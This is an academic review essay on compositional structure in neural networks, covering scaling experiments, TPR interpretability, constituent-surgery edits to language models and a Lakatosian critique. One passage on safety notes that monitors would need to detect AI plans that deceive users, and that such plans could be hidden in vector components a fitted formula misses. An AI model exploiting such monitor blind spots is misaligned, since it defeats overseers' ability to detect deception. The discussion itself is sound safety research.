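In early experiments, larger models did not reliably generalise better. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments from 2022 in which language models turned sentences into formal representations. When researchers trained the models further on the task, larger models did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When researchers put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller models that had been trained further.

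Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied the question in a fully controlled setting. They built a large family of tasks from a small stock of modules. Six modules can be chosen from 32 in 906,192 ways, for example, so a network can't practise every task and has to learn what each module contributes.

In their main experiments, each module is a matrix $\Theta_k$, and a task turns an input $x$ into the output

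$$\Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\Theta_k x\Big)$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of module $k$ (zero if the task doesn't use it), ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ is a matrix that all tasks share. An ordinary feed-forward network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and has to produce the output. It has no built-in knowledge that tasks consist of modules.

With enough training tasks and enough weights, these networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. On new tasks with three modules out of 16, they reached an R² of 1.00 (where 1 means predictions match the correct values perfectly) when the description named the modules directly or in a simple sentence. They reached 0.97 when the only description was a set of worked examples. The number of training tasks they needed also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks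 consistently generalised better, even though they have more room to memorise.

Redhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They proved that a feed-forward network can approximate any such family with a maximum error of $\varepsilon$ using on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}+M$$

neurons, where $M$ is the number of modules. Memorising every task would take exponentially more. The solution that generalises is therefore much smaller than a lookup table when there are many modules, and networks often seem to prefer simple solutions. But nobody has proved that training will find it.

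Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, which computes only weighted sums, to recover a task's modules from a network's internal vectors. The better the decoder worked, the better the network did on new tasks. They found a weaker link of the same kind in four image generators asked to draw scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. These results fit the evidence for TPR-like vectors in language models, although parts can also be recovered from vectors that aren't TPRs.

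Some networks in these experiments failed on new tasks even though they received a description that already listed the modules separately. Their later layers had lost that information. Giving a network separate parts therefore doesn't ensure that it will use them, a weakness Smolensky and colleagues also saw in the second generation.

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) uses a simple case to explain part of the difficulty. A network that only adds up a separate contribution from each part of its input will generalise perfectly on a task like adding numbers. But when the effect of one part depends on another, it can't even learn its training examples. The network then needs nonlinear processing, which may treat new combinations differently from familiar ones.

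The scaling results weaken the claim that networks need specialised components to generalise compositionally. But transformers improved faster than plain feed-forward networks as the number of tasks grew, and Redhardt and colleagues conclude that a network's design still affects how much data it needs. The tasks were also artificial, and nobody knows the full set of modules for real language.

### What the training data must cover

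More data helps only if it contains the right combinations. Every module must appear in training, but that is not enough. Suppose the training tasks combine modules 1 to 4 with each other, and modules 5 to 8 with each other, but never mix the two groups. Redhardt and colleagues proved that different families of tasks can then produce exactly the same training data but differ on the mixed tasks, so no network can learn from the data which family is correct.

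Built-in structure doesn't automatically solve this problem. Earlier researchers found the problem even in networks whose design exactly matched the structure of the tasks. A designer could avoid it only by adding assumptions that rule out all but one of the families. Modules that appear rarely cause a milder version of the problem. The networks in these experiments did noticeably worse on tasks that used them.

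Experiments on images suggest the same. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) changed the amount and variety of training data separately, and found that generalisation depended on variety. When training covered more combinations of concepts, the networks' vectors became closer to a sum of components, one for each concept. They proved that a network with such vectors can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. Two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

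*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that tests can also overstate how well a network generalises. The researchers trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences. "Direct" models learned only the final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learned the result after each function.

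In one experiment, each function replaced letters according to its own random table, so no two sequences of functions had the same overall effect. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences, while the direct models scored 0%, even on sequences of only two functions.

The direct models did much better with more natural functions, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or taking the most frequent letter. But different sequences of these functions often have the same effect. For example, "banana" becomes "a" whether you keep the vowels and then take the most frequent letter, or do the two in the opposite order. Pruthi and colleagues found that the direct models scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, but 4% when none did. Most of the models' apparent ability to combine functions therefore came from recognising overall effects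 they had already learned.

The step-by-step models instead became less accurate when functions appeared in positions or contexts that were rare in training, and they did well only on sequences about as long as those they had trained on.

The study, from November 2026, is one of the most recent behavioural tests of compositional generalisation. It includes a language model, Llama 3-8B, which the researchers trained further to predict the output of short programs. This extra training improved the model's accuracy on new programs substantially if it included other programs that did the same thing, and only minimally otherwise. But Llama 3-8B is much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how well those would do. They are also hard to test because outsiders don't know what their training data contained, so a combination meant to be new may already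 have appeared in it.

The distinction between new data and new functions also limits what the TPR experiments can show. In the copying experiment, the network always performs the same function, and only the digits are new. A network could do this perfectly and still be unable to carry out a new sequence of operations. The success of the step-by-step models suggests that writing out intermediate results can help a network do that, whatever its internal design. Woydt and colleagues make a similar point about Lake and Baroni's network, which has to answer at once, without checking the rules it has inferred.

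### Does internal structure predict generalisation?

If compositional structure is what makes networks generalise, a measure of that structure should predict how well they do. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, proposed such a measure, which they call homomorphism error. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If a network's vectors have this property, it should be possible to calculate the vector for "jump twice" from the vector for "jump" by an operation that works for every verb. With $\Phi(e)$ for the network's vector for an expression $e$, the error for two combined expressions is the distance between

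$$\Phi(e_1\text{ combined with }e_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(e_1)\star\Phi(e_2)$$

where ⋆ is an operation learned from examples. A low error means that the parts and the operation are enough to predict the whole. The measure is more general than a TPR, since ⋆ doesn't have to be binding and addition.

An and Du trained small plain Transformers on commands similar to SCAN's and tested them on longer ones. They inserted up to 15 different meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", at random places in the training commands. As the number of noise words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for modifiers like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. The error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This relationship is strong, but accuracy changed by only 5 points. Noise may have affected both measures separately, so the correlation alone doesn't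 show that the loss of structure caused the loss of accuracy.

They therefore trained a second set of networks with a penalty on the homomorphism error. These networks were significantly more accurate, but it is unclear whether the penalty improved accuracy by making the vectors more compositional. It defines the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and then uses a small additional network to predict this average from the same two vectors. That network could reach an error of zero by learning to average, whatever structure the Transformer had.

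The number of layers had almost no effect in these experiments. By contrast, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that compositional structure depends heavily on the number of layers and the pattern of connections. They trained small feed-forward networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. They changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same thing. Their compositional score is the proportion of weights for which it did.

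The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and was lower in shallower and deeper networks. The researchers also removed neurons whose activity closely resembled that of other neurons, which in one case reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The resulting networks scored above zero on all three test pictures, while networks of the same size produced by three standard methods scored zero, so which connections remained mattered more than how many there were.

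Do and colleagues conclude that scale alone tends to produce tangled networks. This does not necessarily contradict the scaling results, because the two studies measured different things. Redhardt and colleagues tested whether networks give correct answers on new tasks after training on many related ones. Do and colleagues examined the internal organisation of a network that had learned one picture and never had to combine its parts in a new way. Training on a single picture does little to favour reusable parts, so the difference may come from the variety of the training data. The pruning experiment also did not test withheld combinations or include Transformers, so it supports careful design only as a way to obtain tidy networks.

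### Noise and hostile inputs

These two studies are also the closest evidence on the third kind of robustness, although neither used TPR networks. An and Du included noise words in training but tested on clean commands. Their experiment shows that noisy training data can slightly harm generalisation, but it doesn't show how well a trained network performs on noisy input. Do and colleagues disturbed the weights instead of the input.

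Built-in structure could plausibly help because damage to one part of a network made of separate parts should leave the others intact, whereas damage to a network without separate parts could affect everything. Similarly, one wrong word in an input might not disrupt how the network processes the other words. But this reasoning could fail, because a TPR with overlapping roles spreads the effect of one filler to the others, and a network that represents structure precisely may easily get that structure wrong when the input is misleading. Existing tests don't settle whether structure helps.

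Hostile inputs are harder still. An attacker searches for the input that a network handles worst, so high average accuracy on randomly chosen new combinations offers little protection. A fair test would have attackers spend equal effort searching for failures in a TPR network and in an equally accurate plain network.

### What AI does without built-in TPRs

General-purpose AI models now do original research in mathematics, and none is reported to use TPR components. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, for example on the unit distance problem. In November, AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Epoch AI sorts the open problems in its own collection into tiers by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions.

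Unlike the answers to ordinary test questions, the solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data. A long proof also has to combine familiar definitions and methods in ways that nobody has tried. These results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can handle new combinations of known parts at a very high level, even though they don't come from controlled experiments.

The mathematical results refute the claim that an AI needs TPRs designed into it to do advanced abstract reasoning. They don't refute the claim that an AI needs compositional structure in its vectors, however that structure got there, because the models that solve open problems may have learned TPR-like vectors during training, as the language models that McCoy and colleagues examined did. But the results remove the most urgent practical reason for building the structure in by hand.

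The results also leave open how much data a network needs. Lake and Baroni's participants learned their miniature language from 14 examples, while their network needed 100,000 episodes of practice before it could do the same. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the participants had a lifetime of experience with language. Leading language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. The best evidence for built-in structure is still that it can reduce the number of examples a network needs, as in the copying experiment.

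To find out whether the advantage lasts, researchers would have to train TPR networks and equally well-tuned plain networks of the same size on increasing amounts of data. If the gap closes quickly, built-in structure mainly reduces the amount of training needed, but if the gap persists for rare combinations, structure improves generalisation in a way that scale doesn't.

Solving open problems also doesn't show that a system is reliable. A system can make many failed attempts at a proof and still succeed, because a mathematician or a proof checker such as Lean can reject the failures. Someone who relies on an AI to translate a contract or control a machine may have no such check, and needs to know how often the AI makes mistakes on unfamiliar cases. Solving open problems doesn't show that error rate, and neither do the small artificial tests on which TPR networks have done best.

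## Does compositional structure make networks easier to understand and control?

The 2022 promise of "comprehensible" AI contains three claims: people should be able to read the roles a network has learned, trace its wrong answers to particular internal mistakes, and change its behaviour by editing its vectors. The claim about editing has by far the best evidence, nearly all of it from ordinary networks without built-in TPRs.

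### Reading the roles of a question-answering network

The most detailed attempt to interpret a network with built-in TPRs is *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* by Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017). Their network, called QANet in the 2022 article, answers questions about Wikipedia articles by selecting a span of the text. They replaced one LSTM layer of BiDAF, a strong existing system, with a layer that encodes each word as the tensor product of a filler and a role. This layer chooses from 100 fillers and 20 roles, none of which has a meaning before training. A penalty during training pushes it towards a single filler and a single role for each word, although it can still blend them.

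After training, Palangi and colleagues looked at which words in the questions selected each role, and named the role accordingly:

| Role | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiners | 96% of the words that strongly select it are determiners, and 70% of all uses of "a", "an" and "the" select it |
| 17 | Verbs and adjectives | 82% of the words that select it are verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs select it |
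| 10 | Plural | Every "areas" is above a threshold and every "area" below it |
| 6 | Subject | 111 of 124 uses of "he" select it, but only 1 of 27 uses of "him" |
| 1 | Question phrase | Typical phrases are "how many teams" and "what famous event in history" |

These roles are partly interpretable. Readers can guess that a word with role 17 is a verb or adjective, but searching for verbs by role 17 would miss 96% of them. The researchers also set a different threshold for each role, and for role 6 they used a much lower threshold for "they" and "them" than for "he" and "him".

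The fillers are similarly uneven. The words associated with filler 27 include occupations such as "composer" and "mathematician", but also "how" and "strict". Those associated with filler 2 include "phrase", "God" and "nickname", and Palangi and colleagues found no common meaning among them. They judged the fillers by inspecting lists of words, so they could have read too much into some of them.

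They also concluded that making a network readable doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, because their network gave exactly the right answer to 66.6% of the test questions and BiDAF to 67.1%. But their score came from a network with 600 fillers, 100 roles and an extra gate. The network they interpreted was much smaller, so the score doesn't show how accurate the readable version was.

### Captions, fractions and robot commands

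Huang and colleagues point out that the design of the first captioning model allows the network to learn TPRs but doesn't force it to. They interpret the learned roles as a mixture of position and grammar. In "a man standing in a room with a suitcase", the first two words would have the roles "first" and "second", while "standing" would have the role of a verb. For the second captioning model, they found enough grammatical information in the unbinding vectors to build a part-of-speech tagger and a parser that take these vectors as input. This is not very surprising, because the network uses the vectors to choose each next word, so they have to carry information about what kind of word should come next.

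The TP-Transformer's roles for fractions are more interesting. Dividing one fraction by another follows the rule

$$\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{a\times d}{b\times c}$$

so $a$ and $d$ both end up on top, although $a$ starts at the top of the upper fraction and $d$ at the bottom of the lower one. According to Smolensky and colleagues, the trained network gives both positions the same role. That is what a network using the rule might do, but the shared role alone doesn't show that the network uses it. A researcher would have to change the role and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

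The most complete interpretation is of an ordinary recurrent network with no built-in TPRs. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained such a network on SCAN, a language of commands like "jump twice". It got 98.5% of the test commands right on a random split, where such networks do well. None of the researchers' hand-written role schemes fitted its vectors well, and the best gave 44% accuracy. They therefore built ROLE, a version of DISCOVER that learns its own scheme of up to 50 roles. The decoder got 94.8% of the commands right when they gave it ROLE's vectors instead of the encoder's.

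They then worked out what the roles meant. The network's vectors contain role 30 only when the command contains "and", and role 17 only when it contains "after". In a command with "after", role 8 goes to the last word before "after" and role 46 to the last word of the whole command. These are the positions where "twice" or "thrice" would appear. The researchers used such observations to write rules that correctly predict every role ROLE assigns for 98.7% of the test commands.

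This account is much fuller than the one for the question-answering network, but SCAN has only thirteen words and no irregularities. When Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to four models that encode ordinary English sentences, they found no evidence of compositional structure. For Skip-thought, one of the four, a scheme that ignores word order fit slightly better than the learned roles. All four models predate large language models, where McCoy and colleagues later had more success.

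### Tracing a wrong answer

Palangi and colleagues also give the main example of diagnosing a network's errors. Many of their questions mention the TV programme *Doctor Who*, where "Who" is part of the name. The network usually assigned this "Who" a filler that the researchers interpret as marking names (number 98), but in 27 cases it assigned the filler for question words (number 52). In one of these cases, the question was "What type/genre of TV show is Doctor Who?" and the network answered "Time Lord", which would have suited a question beginning with "who".

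The 2022 article reports that a wrong answer was five times as likely when the network chose the wrong filler. The original figures support a narrower claim, because they seem to describe which mistakes the network made, not how often it was wrong. After choosing the question-word filler, the network gave nine wrong answers, and four of them (44%) were answers to a "who" question. With the name filler, 9% of wrong answers were of this kind. (The original text refers to filler 25 here, apparently a slip for 52, since no "Who" in the programme's name received filler 25.) If the nine wrong answers came from the 27 mislabelled cases, the network was wrong a third of the time, which is not unusual for this type of system.

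The difference is also based on four answers, and the wrong filler may not have caused them. An unusual question could have separately caused both the wrong filler and the wrong answer. The researchers could have tested this by replacing the filler in the network's vector and checking whether "Time Lord" disappeared.

The fillers were not fully reliable labels either. Of the 45 uses of "who" as a relative pronoun, as in "the actor who", 26 received the name filler and only 14 received the filler that the researchers interpret as marking relative pronouns. The example shows that a readable internal state can suggest why an answer went wrong, but it doesn't yet provide a general method for finding the causes of errors.

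### Subtracting one part and adding another

Soulos and colleagues did make such replacements in their SCAN network, using a method they called constituent surgery. A TPR is a sum of filler-role pairs, so one can replace a part by subtracting its pair and adding another. To turn "jump twice" into "jump thrice", the edit is

$$v'=v-W(f_{twice}\otimes r)+W(f_{thrice}\otimes r)$$

where $v$ is the network's own vector for "jump twice", $r$ is the role of the last word, and the fillers, the role and $W$ come from the fitted formula. The edit adjusts the whole vector by a precise amount, and there is no single unit that stands for "twice". With $v$, the decoder produces JUMP JUMP. With $v'$, it produces JUMP JUMP JUMP.

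This tests more than replacing the whole vector does, because each part must have the right effect. Soulos and colleagues also made several edits in a row. In one example, five edits changed an eight-word command, and its output grew from 13 actions to 30, all of them correct. However, they only swapped words of the same grammatical type, and they did not change "and" or "after" because doing so would alter the roles of many other words.

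Researchers already had other ways to edit a network's vectors. In activation patching, they copy a vector from the network's processing of one input into its processing of another. In steering, they add a vector, usually averaged from examples of a desired behaviour. Constituent surgery instead calculates the edit from a general formula, so it can in principle produce a combination for which researchers have no example.

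The same arithmetic may work on whole networks. In *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2025) treated all the weights of a trained network as one vector. They created networks with new functions by adding and subtracting such vectors.

### Thirty-one kinds of edit

McCoy and colleagues applied constituent surgery to GPT-OSS-20b in August 2026, on the same six tasks for which they had fitted TPR formulas. They tried 31 kinds of edit. On average, the model's answer matched the edited input 90.3% of the time. Some edits changed a filler, and others moved a filler to a new role:

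| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change one number | 97.8% |
| Python code | Change an element of a list | 99% |
| Python code | Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Python code | Change which list the function uses | 96% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Python code | Move a letter from one list to the other | 95.0% |
| Past to present tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
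| Past to present tense | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Past to present tense | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Nearly all of these examples are above the 90.3% average, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

The grammatical edits are the most impressive. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When they moved a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one, the model also made the verb inside the clause plural. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed.

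The researchers made these edits in every layer and at every token whose vector should contain the changed part, then repeated them at only the token or tokens being changed. Edits to fillers still worked almost as well, but edits to roles became substantially less accurate. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and to spread information about its place in the structure over many tokens. Changing who did what to whom therefore requires knowing which other vectors carry that information.

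McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 90.3% and 100% as evidence that the model's symbols are only approximate. But GPT-OSS also makes mistakes on unedited inputs, especially in logic, so the edits may not cause all of the gap.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses the information in the fitted vectors. They are weaker evidence that "polite" as subject and "polite" as object share a part, because the same edits would work if the network stored an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair. This is a real possibility, since edits to numbers in the arithmetic task were 97.8% accurate even though the formula had failed the withheld-pair test. The main evidence for shared parts is therefore the withheld-pair tests, which GPT-OSS passed on the other five tasks.

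### Two ways to edit an Othello board

OthelloGPT allows a direct comparison between TPR edits and simpler ones, because earlier researchers had edited its board with the 192 separate directions for squares and their states. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 positions by changing the contents of one or more squares in the model's vectors and comparing its predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. Both methods reduced the errors almost to zero, even with several changes at once. The researchers tried a range of strengths for each edit, so these results apply to edits at a well-chosen strength.

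TPRs thus gave no visible advantage in control. They did show how the 192 directions relate to each other, because Lee and colleagues could closely approximate them from a smaller set of vectors for squares and states. When they instead used a standard method to compress the directions to the same number of learned values as the TPR, accuracy was only 85%, compared with 99% for the TPR.

Lee and colleagues' controls are a good model for this kind of work. They trained one TPR probe on boards with randomly chosen contents and another on real boards, with the model's activations replaced by sums of random vectors. Both probes reached 99% accuracy on their own data, so high accuracy can't show that OthelloGPT organises its board in any particular way. For OthelloGPT, the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their learned vectors were,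 compared with 24% and 3% for the two controls. OthelloGPT's activations therefore contain some of the geometry of the board, but Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the model represents the board as a TPR.

### One structure behind four methods

If TPR structure is common in networks, it might explain why several apparently unrelated interpretation methods work. Zhang and McCoy tested this idea by fitting a TPR formula to a network and constructing four existing methods from the formula.

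The first is the additive analogy, as in king − man + woman = queen. If the sentences in each of two pairs differ only in having "chef" or "actor" as the subject, subtracting one sentence's vector from the other's cancels everything else, so the difference should be the same for both pairs. When Zhang and McCoy calculated this difference from the formula, the resulting analogies were at least as accurate as those calculated from the networks' own vectors for other sentences.

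The second method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one fact from a vector, such as the subject of a sentence. The formula gives such a probe without further training. This probe reverses $W$ as well as possible, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with each word's vector. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and both kinds were less accurate at the same positions.

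The third method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a vector into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers usually let training find the features and then try to name them. Zhang and McCoy instead constructed one feature for each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject". These features accounted for 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained features. They matched the intended concepts better than trained features did, partly because Zhang and McCoy had supplied the concepts.

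The last method is activation patching. In one example, OLMo-2-13B had to predict the next word after "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Standard patching copies vectors from a prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor", but Zhang and McCoy calculated the change from the formula instead. Across all layers and positions, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.9998, and the results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS were just as close.

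A single fitted formula replaced four separate procedures, which is a real simplification. But analogies, patching and features for filler-role pairs need only vectors that add up, so they would work without shared parts, like the edits to GPT-OSS. The probes make more use of the TPR, since they reuse the same filler vectors for different roles. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy also found that the formula could predict vectors for pairs they had left out of the fitting. Their tests used only six-number sequences and sentences with a fixed pattern, 77 occupations and five verbs, so they don't show that the four methods share an explanation in ordinary text.

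### Which objections apply?

A successful probe may reveal little about a network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can learn a task by itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label, and some probes learned the labels. Soulos and colleagues raise a different problem. Networks sometimes fail at a task even though their vectors contain the information they need, so a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

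Both problems affect the tagger and parser built from the captioning model's vectors. Only the second affects the roles in the question-answering network, since Palangi and colleagues read them from the layer's choices without training a probe. Neither is a serious problem for constituent surgery, which succeeds only if the network's own behaviour changes as predicted.

Successful edits don't show that an explanation of a network is the only one that works. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that, even for very small networks, several different explanations can pass the same tests equally well. This objection applies to OthelloGPT, where two descriptions of the board support equally good edits. It also applies to the language models. As McCoy and colleagues accept, a good fit doesn't establish the exact type of TPR or the exact roles, and successful edits don't establish them either.

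Denis Sutter and colleagues made a more radical objection in 2025. Many tests translate a network's vectors into the variables of a proposed algorithm and then edit those variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be complicated enough, almost any network will match almost any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. In that case, the translation performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

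The TPR results are much less exposed to this problem. The formula only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed matrix. The researchers fitted it to the network's vectors without using the effects of edits, whereas some rival methods train the translation to make edits succeed. The method can also fail, as it did with the wrong role schemes and with edits that ignored sentence structure. The remaining weakness is the parser that assigns roles to the input before the researchers apply the formula. In Python code, for example, the parser determines that a letter is second in the list called x. A reader could credit the network with analysis that the parser did. The edits reduce this risk, because GPT-OSS has to produce the new answer itself, but they don't show how it works out the roles from raw text.

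### Does structure need to be built in?

These results weaken the argument that networks need built-in TPRs to be comprehensible. The clearest set of roles came from an ordinary recurrent network, and the most varied edits came from an ordinary language model. The roles in networks with built-in TPRs were only partly readable, and researchers still had to name them after training. Palangi and colleagues didn't report the same analysis for the LSTM layer that the TPR layer replaced, so we don't know how much readability the TPR layer added.

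One practical advantage of designed structure is that researchers know where to look. In the question-answering network, they can read the chosen filler and role directly from particular units. In GPT-OSS, they first had to propose a role scheme and fit a formula to every layer, which took a lot of computation. The hand-programmed Transformer is even easier to interpret because its designers chose the meaning of every variable, but it is not a trained network.

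The two approaches can also support each other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that studying emergent structure could show designers what to build in. A design could correct flaws in the structure that networks learn, or help them learn good structure from fewer examples. Training could also make learned structure easier to read by favoring nearly discrete choices, as the penalty in the question-answering network did. This might conflict with the Continuity Principle, because a role is easiest to name when each word has exactly one.

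### What this offers for safety

Smolensky and colleagues presented constituent surgery as a way to control harmful outputs, such as those that reflect social biases. But the edits so far change what a network encodes about its input, not how it responds to that input. For example, one edit makes the SCAN network carry out "jump thrice" instead of "jump twice", but a user could get the same result by typing "jump thrice". To remove a bias, researchers would have to change how the network processes descriptions of people, and neither DISCOVER nor constituent surgery describes that processing.

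The methods could be more useful for monitoring. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found single directions for toxicity and refusal in language models' vectors. A single direction may be enough to detect a topic or tone, but not to distinguish a plan in which the AI deceives the user from one in which the user deceives a third person. Both plans involve deception and a user, so a monitor would need to identify who is deceiving whom. TPRs offer a precise hypothesis about where to find that information.

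This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments used tasks whose structure the researchers already knew. Nobody can write down the correct roles for an AI's plans as they can for a line of Python. A monitor would have to discover the roles itself, as ROLE did for thirteen words, but for unrestricted text.

It would also have to account for what the formula leaves out, such as some of the variation in the vectors for full stops. That variation may be harmless noise, or context unrelated to the task. But a monitor that reads only the part the formula explains would miss a harmful plan encoded in the rest.

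## What would count against the programme?

No single experiment could refute the claim that human-level intelligence needs both principles at once. If a network with built-in TPRs did badly, its designers could blame its size, its training or the way it used the TPRs, and they might be right. Scientists can defend many theories in this way, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging such theories.

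### Core and belt

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos wanted scientists to judge a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories that share some central claims, which he called the hard core. The hard core usually predicts nothing observable by itself. For example, astronomers can't use Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be tonight until they add assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies involved. Lakatos called such assumptions the protective belt. When a prediction fails, scientists can deduce only that something in the core or the belt is false, and those in the programme normally change the belt. If a planet strays from its predicted path, they look for an unseen body pulling on it before they give up Newton's laws.

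This could excuse any failure, so Lakatos required the changes to yield new predictions. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and its rivals don't, and if some of these predictions come true. Newton's theory passed this test when Halley's comet returned at the time and place Edmond Halley had calculated. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters explain each failure afterwards. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but, as *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains, he didn't require experiments to confirm them every time.

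Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, applied this scheme to neural networks as models of the brain. They treat a network's failures as clues to what the next model needs. They also describe it as a sign of degeneration when researchers keep confirming very similar ideas. This could happen in TPR research if researchers kept fitting TPRs to one tidy task after another.

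The core of neurocompositional computing is the two principles and the claim that human-level intelligence needs both in the same encodings. The protective belt includes the claims that TPRs are the right way to combine the principles, that designers should build them in, and that particular designs do this well. Lakatos also expected a programme to suggest what to try next, and the 2022 list of third-generation features does so. The list also shows how the belt protects the core, because when second-generation networks gained less than full compositionality should bring, Smolensky and colleagues concluded that the networks were incomplete and kept the principles.

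### Six claims that could fail

The 2022 article doesn't say what would refute its claims, so the second column below is a reconstruction.

| Claim | Result that would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More built-in structure improves generalisation when size, data and tuning are equal | Plain networks handle withheld combinations equally well after equal tuning | Favourable on small tasks, but few comparisons matched all three |
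| The advantage persists with scale | The advantage disappears as networks and training data grow | Open, though plain networks improve with scale on artificial tasks |
| Successful networks contain role-filler structure and failing ones lack it | A network generalises without the structure, or has it and fails | Many successful networks have it, but researchers have examined few failing ones |
| Damaging the structure damages behaviour | Deleting it does no more harm than deleting a random part of the same size | Edits to GPT-OSS usually work, but they replace parts instead of deleting them |
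| Explicit roles allow better control than emergent ones | Edits to plain networks work as well, with as few side effects | The most varied edits come from a plain network, and a direct comparison is missing |
| Graded roles help with graded tasks | Networks limited to all-or-none roles do equally well | Nearly discrete roles gave the better results in summarisation |

The last claim is needed because the other five test only the Compositionality Principle. Every ordinary neural network computes with real numbers, so it satisfies the Continuity Principle in a weak sense, however it encodes structure. The stronger claim is that letting parts of a structure be partially present is useful, and the natural way to test this is to compare against a network with all-or-none roles.

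### Credit for the Transformer

Transformers were already successful by 2022, when Smolensky and colleagues classified them as first-generation neurocompositional networks and credited much of their power to compositional structure. By Lakatos's standard, explaining a success that has already happened gives a programme little support.

The larger danger is that the programme can explain every possible outcome:

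- If TPR networks beat plain ones, built-in structure helps.
- If plain networks catch up, they have developed the structure themselves.
- If a network has the structure but fails on new combinations, it formed the structure only for combinations in its training data.
- If a network succeeds and no structure turns up, the researcher tried the wrong roles.

Each explanation is reasonable, and some have evidence behind them. But if researchers can pick whichever one fits after seeing the result, the theory doesn't predict anything.

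Defenders have two good replies. The first is that the classification depends on a design feature, the graph of attention links, which anyone can identify without knowing how a network scored. Smolensky and colleagues could therefore rank the LSTM, the Transformer and the TP-Transformer from their designs alone, and the copying experiment could have contradicted that ranking.

The other reply is that Smolensky raised the possibility of emergent TPRs in 1990, as McCoy and colleagues point out, so the idea wasn't invented to explain the success of language models. Emergent TPRs are the programme's best candidate for a novel prediction, because someone who thought that neural networks made symbols unnecessary would have had little reason to expect them. But the prediction was loose, since Smolensky didn't specify which networks would learn TPRs or how closely their vectors would have to fit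 one.

The 1990 forecast has also held up better than the 2022 diagnosis. According to the 2022 article, an ordinary Transformer doesn't pass its graph of relations on to later layers, but GPT-OSS does carry such information forward. Lakatos would allow the programme to drop that claim and keep its core, but it would then lose a main reason for building second-generation networks.

### No agreed measure of structure

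Smolensky and colleagues conclude from the copying experiment that generalisation improves with a network's "degree of neurocompositionality". They describe the LSTM as having little compositional structure, the Transformer as mildly neurocompositional and the TP-Transformer as more thoroughly so. These labels describe the networks' designs, and no measurement of the networks' vectors supports them. The labels also give no way to compare a TP-Transformer with a large language model that has learned its own roles. Without a measure of neurocompositionality, supporters can call any successful network compositional, so no result could count against the third claim in the table.

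The problem extends beyond this programme. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, argues that researchers lack reliable methods for describing how networks structure their representations and which structures help them generalise. Conklin, who once interned under Smolensky, proposes measures based on information theory and applies them to models with between 1 million and 12 billion weights. Conklin wants a method to examine the vectors directly, without inferring their structure from test scores, and to use little enough computation to run throughout training. The first requirement is essential here because, if the measure of compositional structure used scores on new combinations, compositional networks would generalise well by definition.

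Existing tests of compositionality sometimes give different results. For example, GPT-OSS's vectors for arithmetic count as compositional by the accuracy of the fitted formula but not by the withheld-pair test. The withheld-pair test is better for this purpose because it checks for shared parts.

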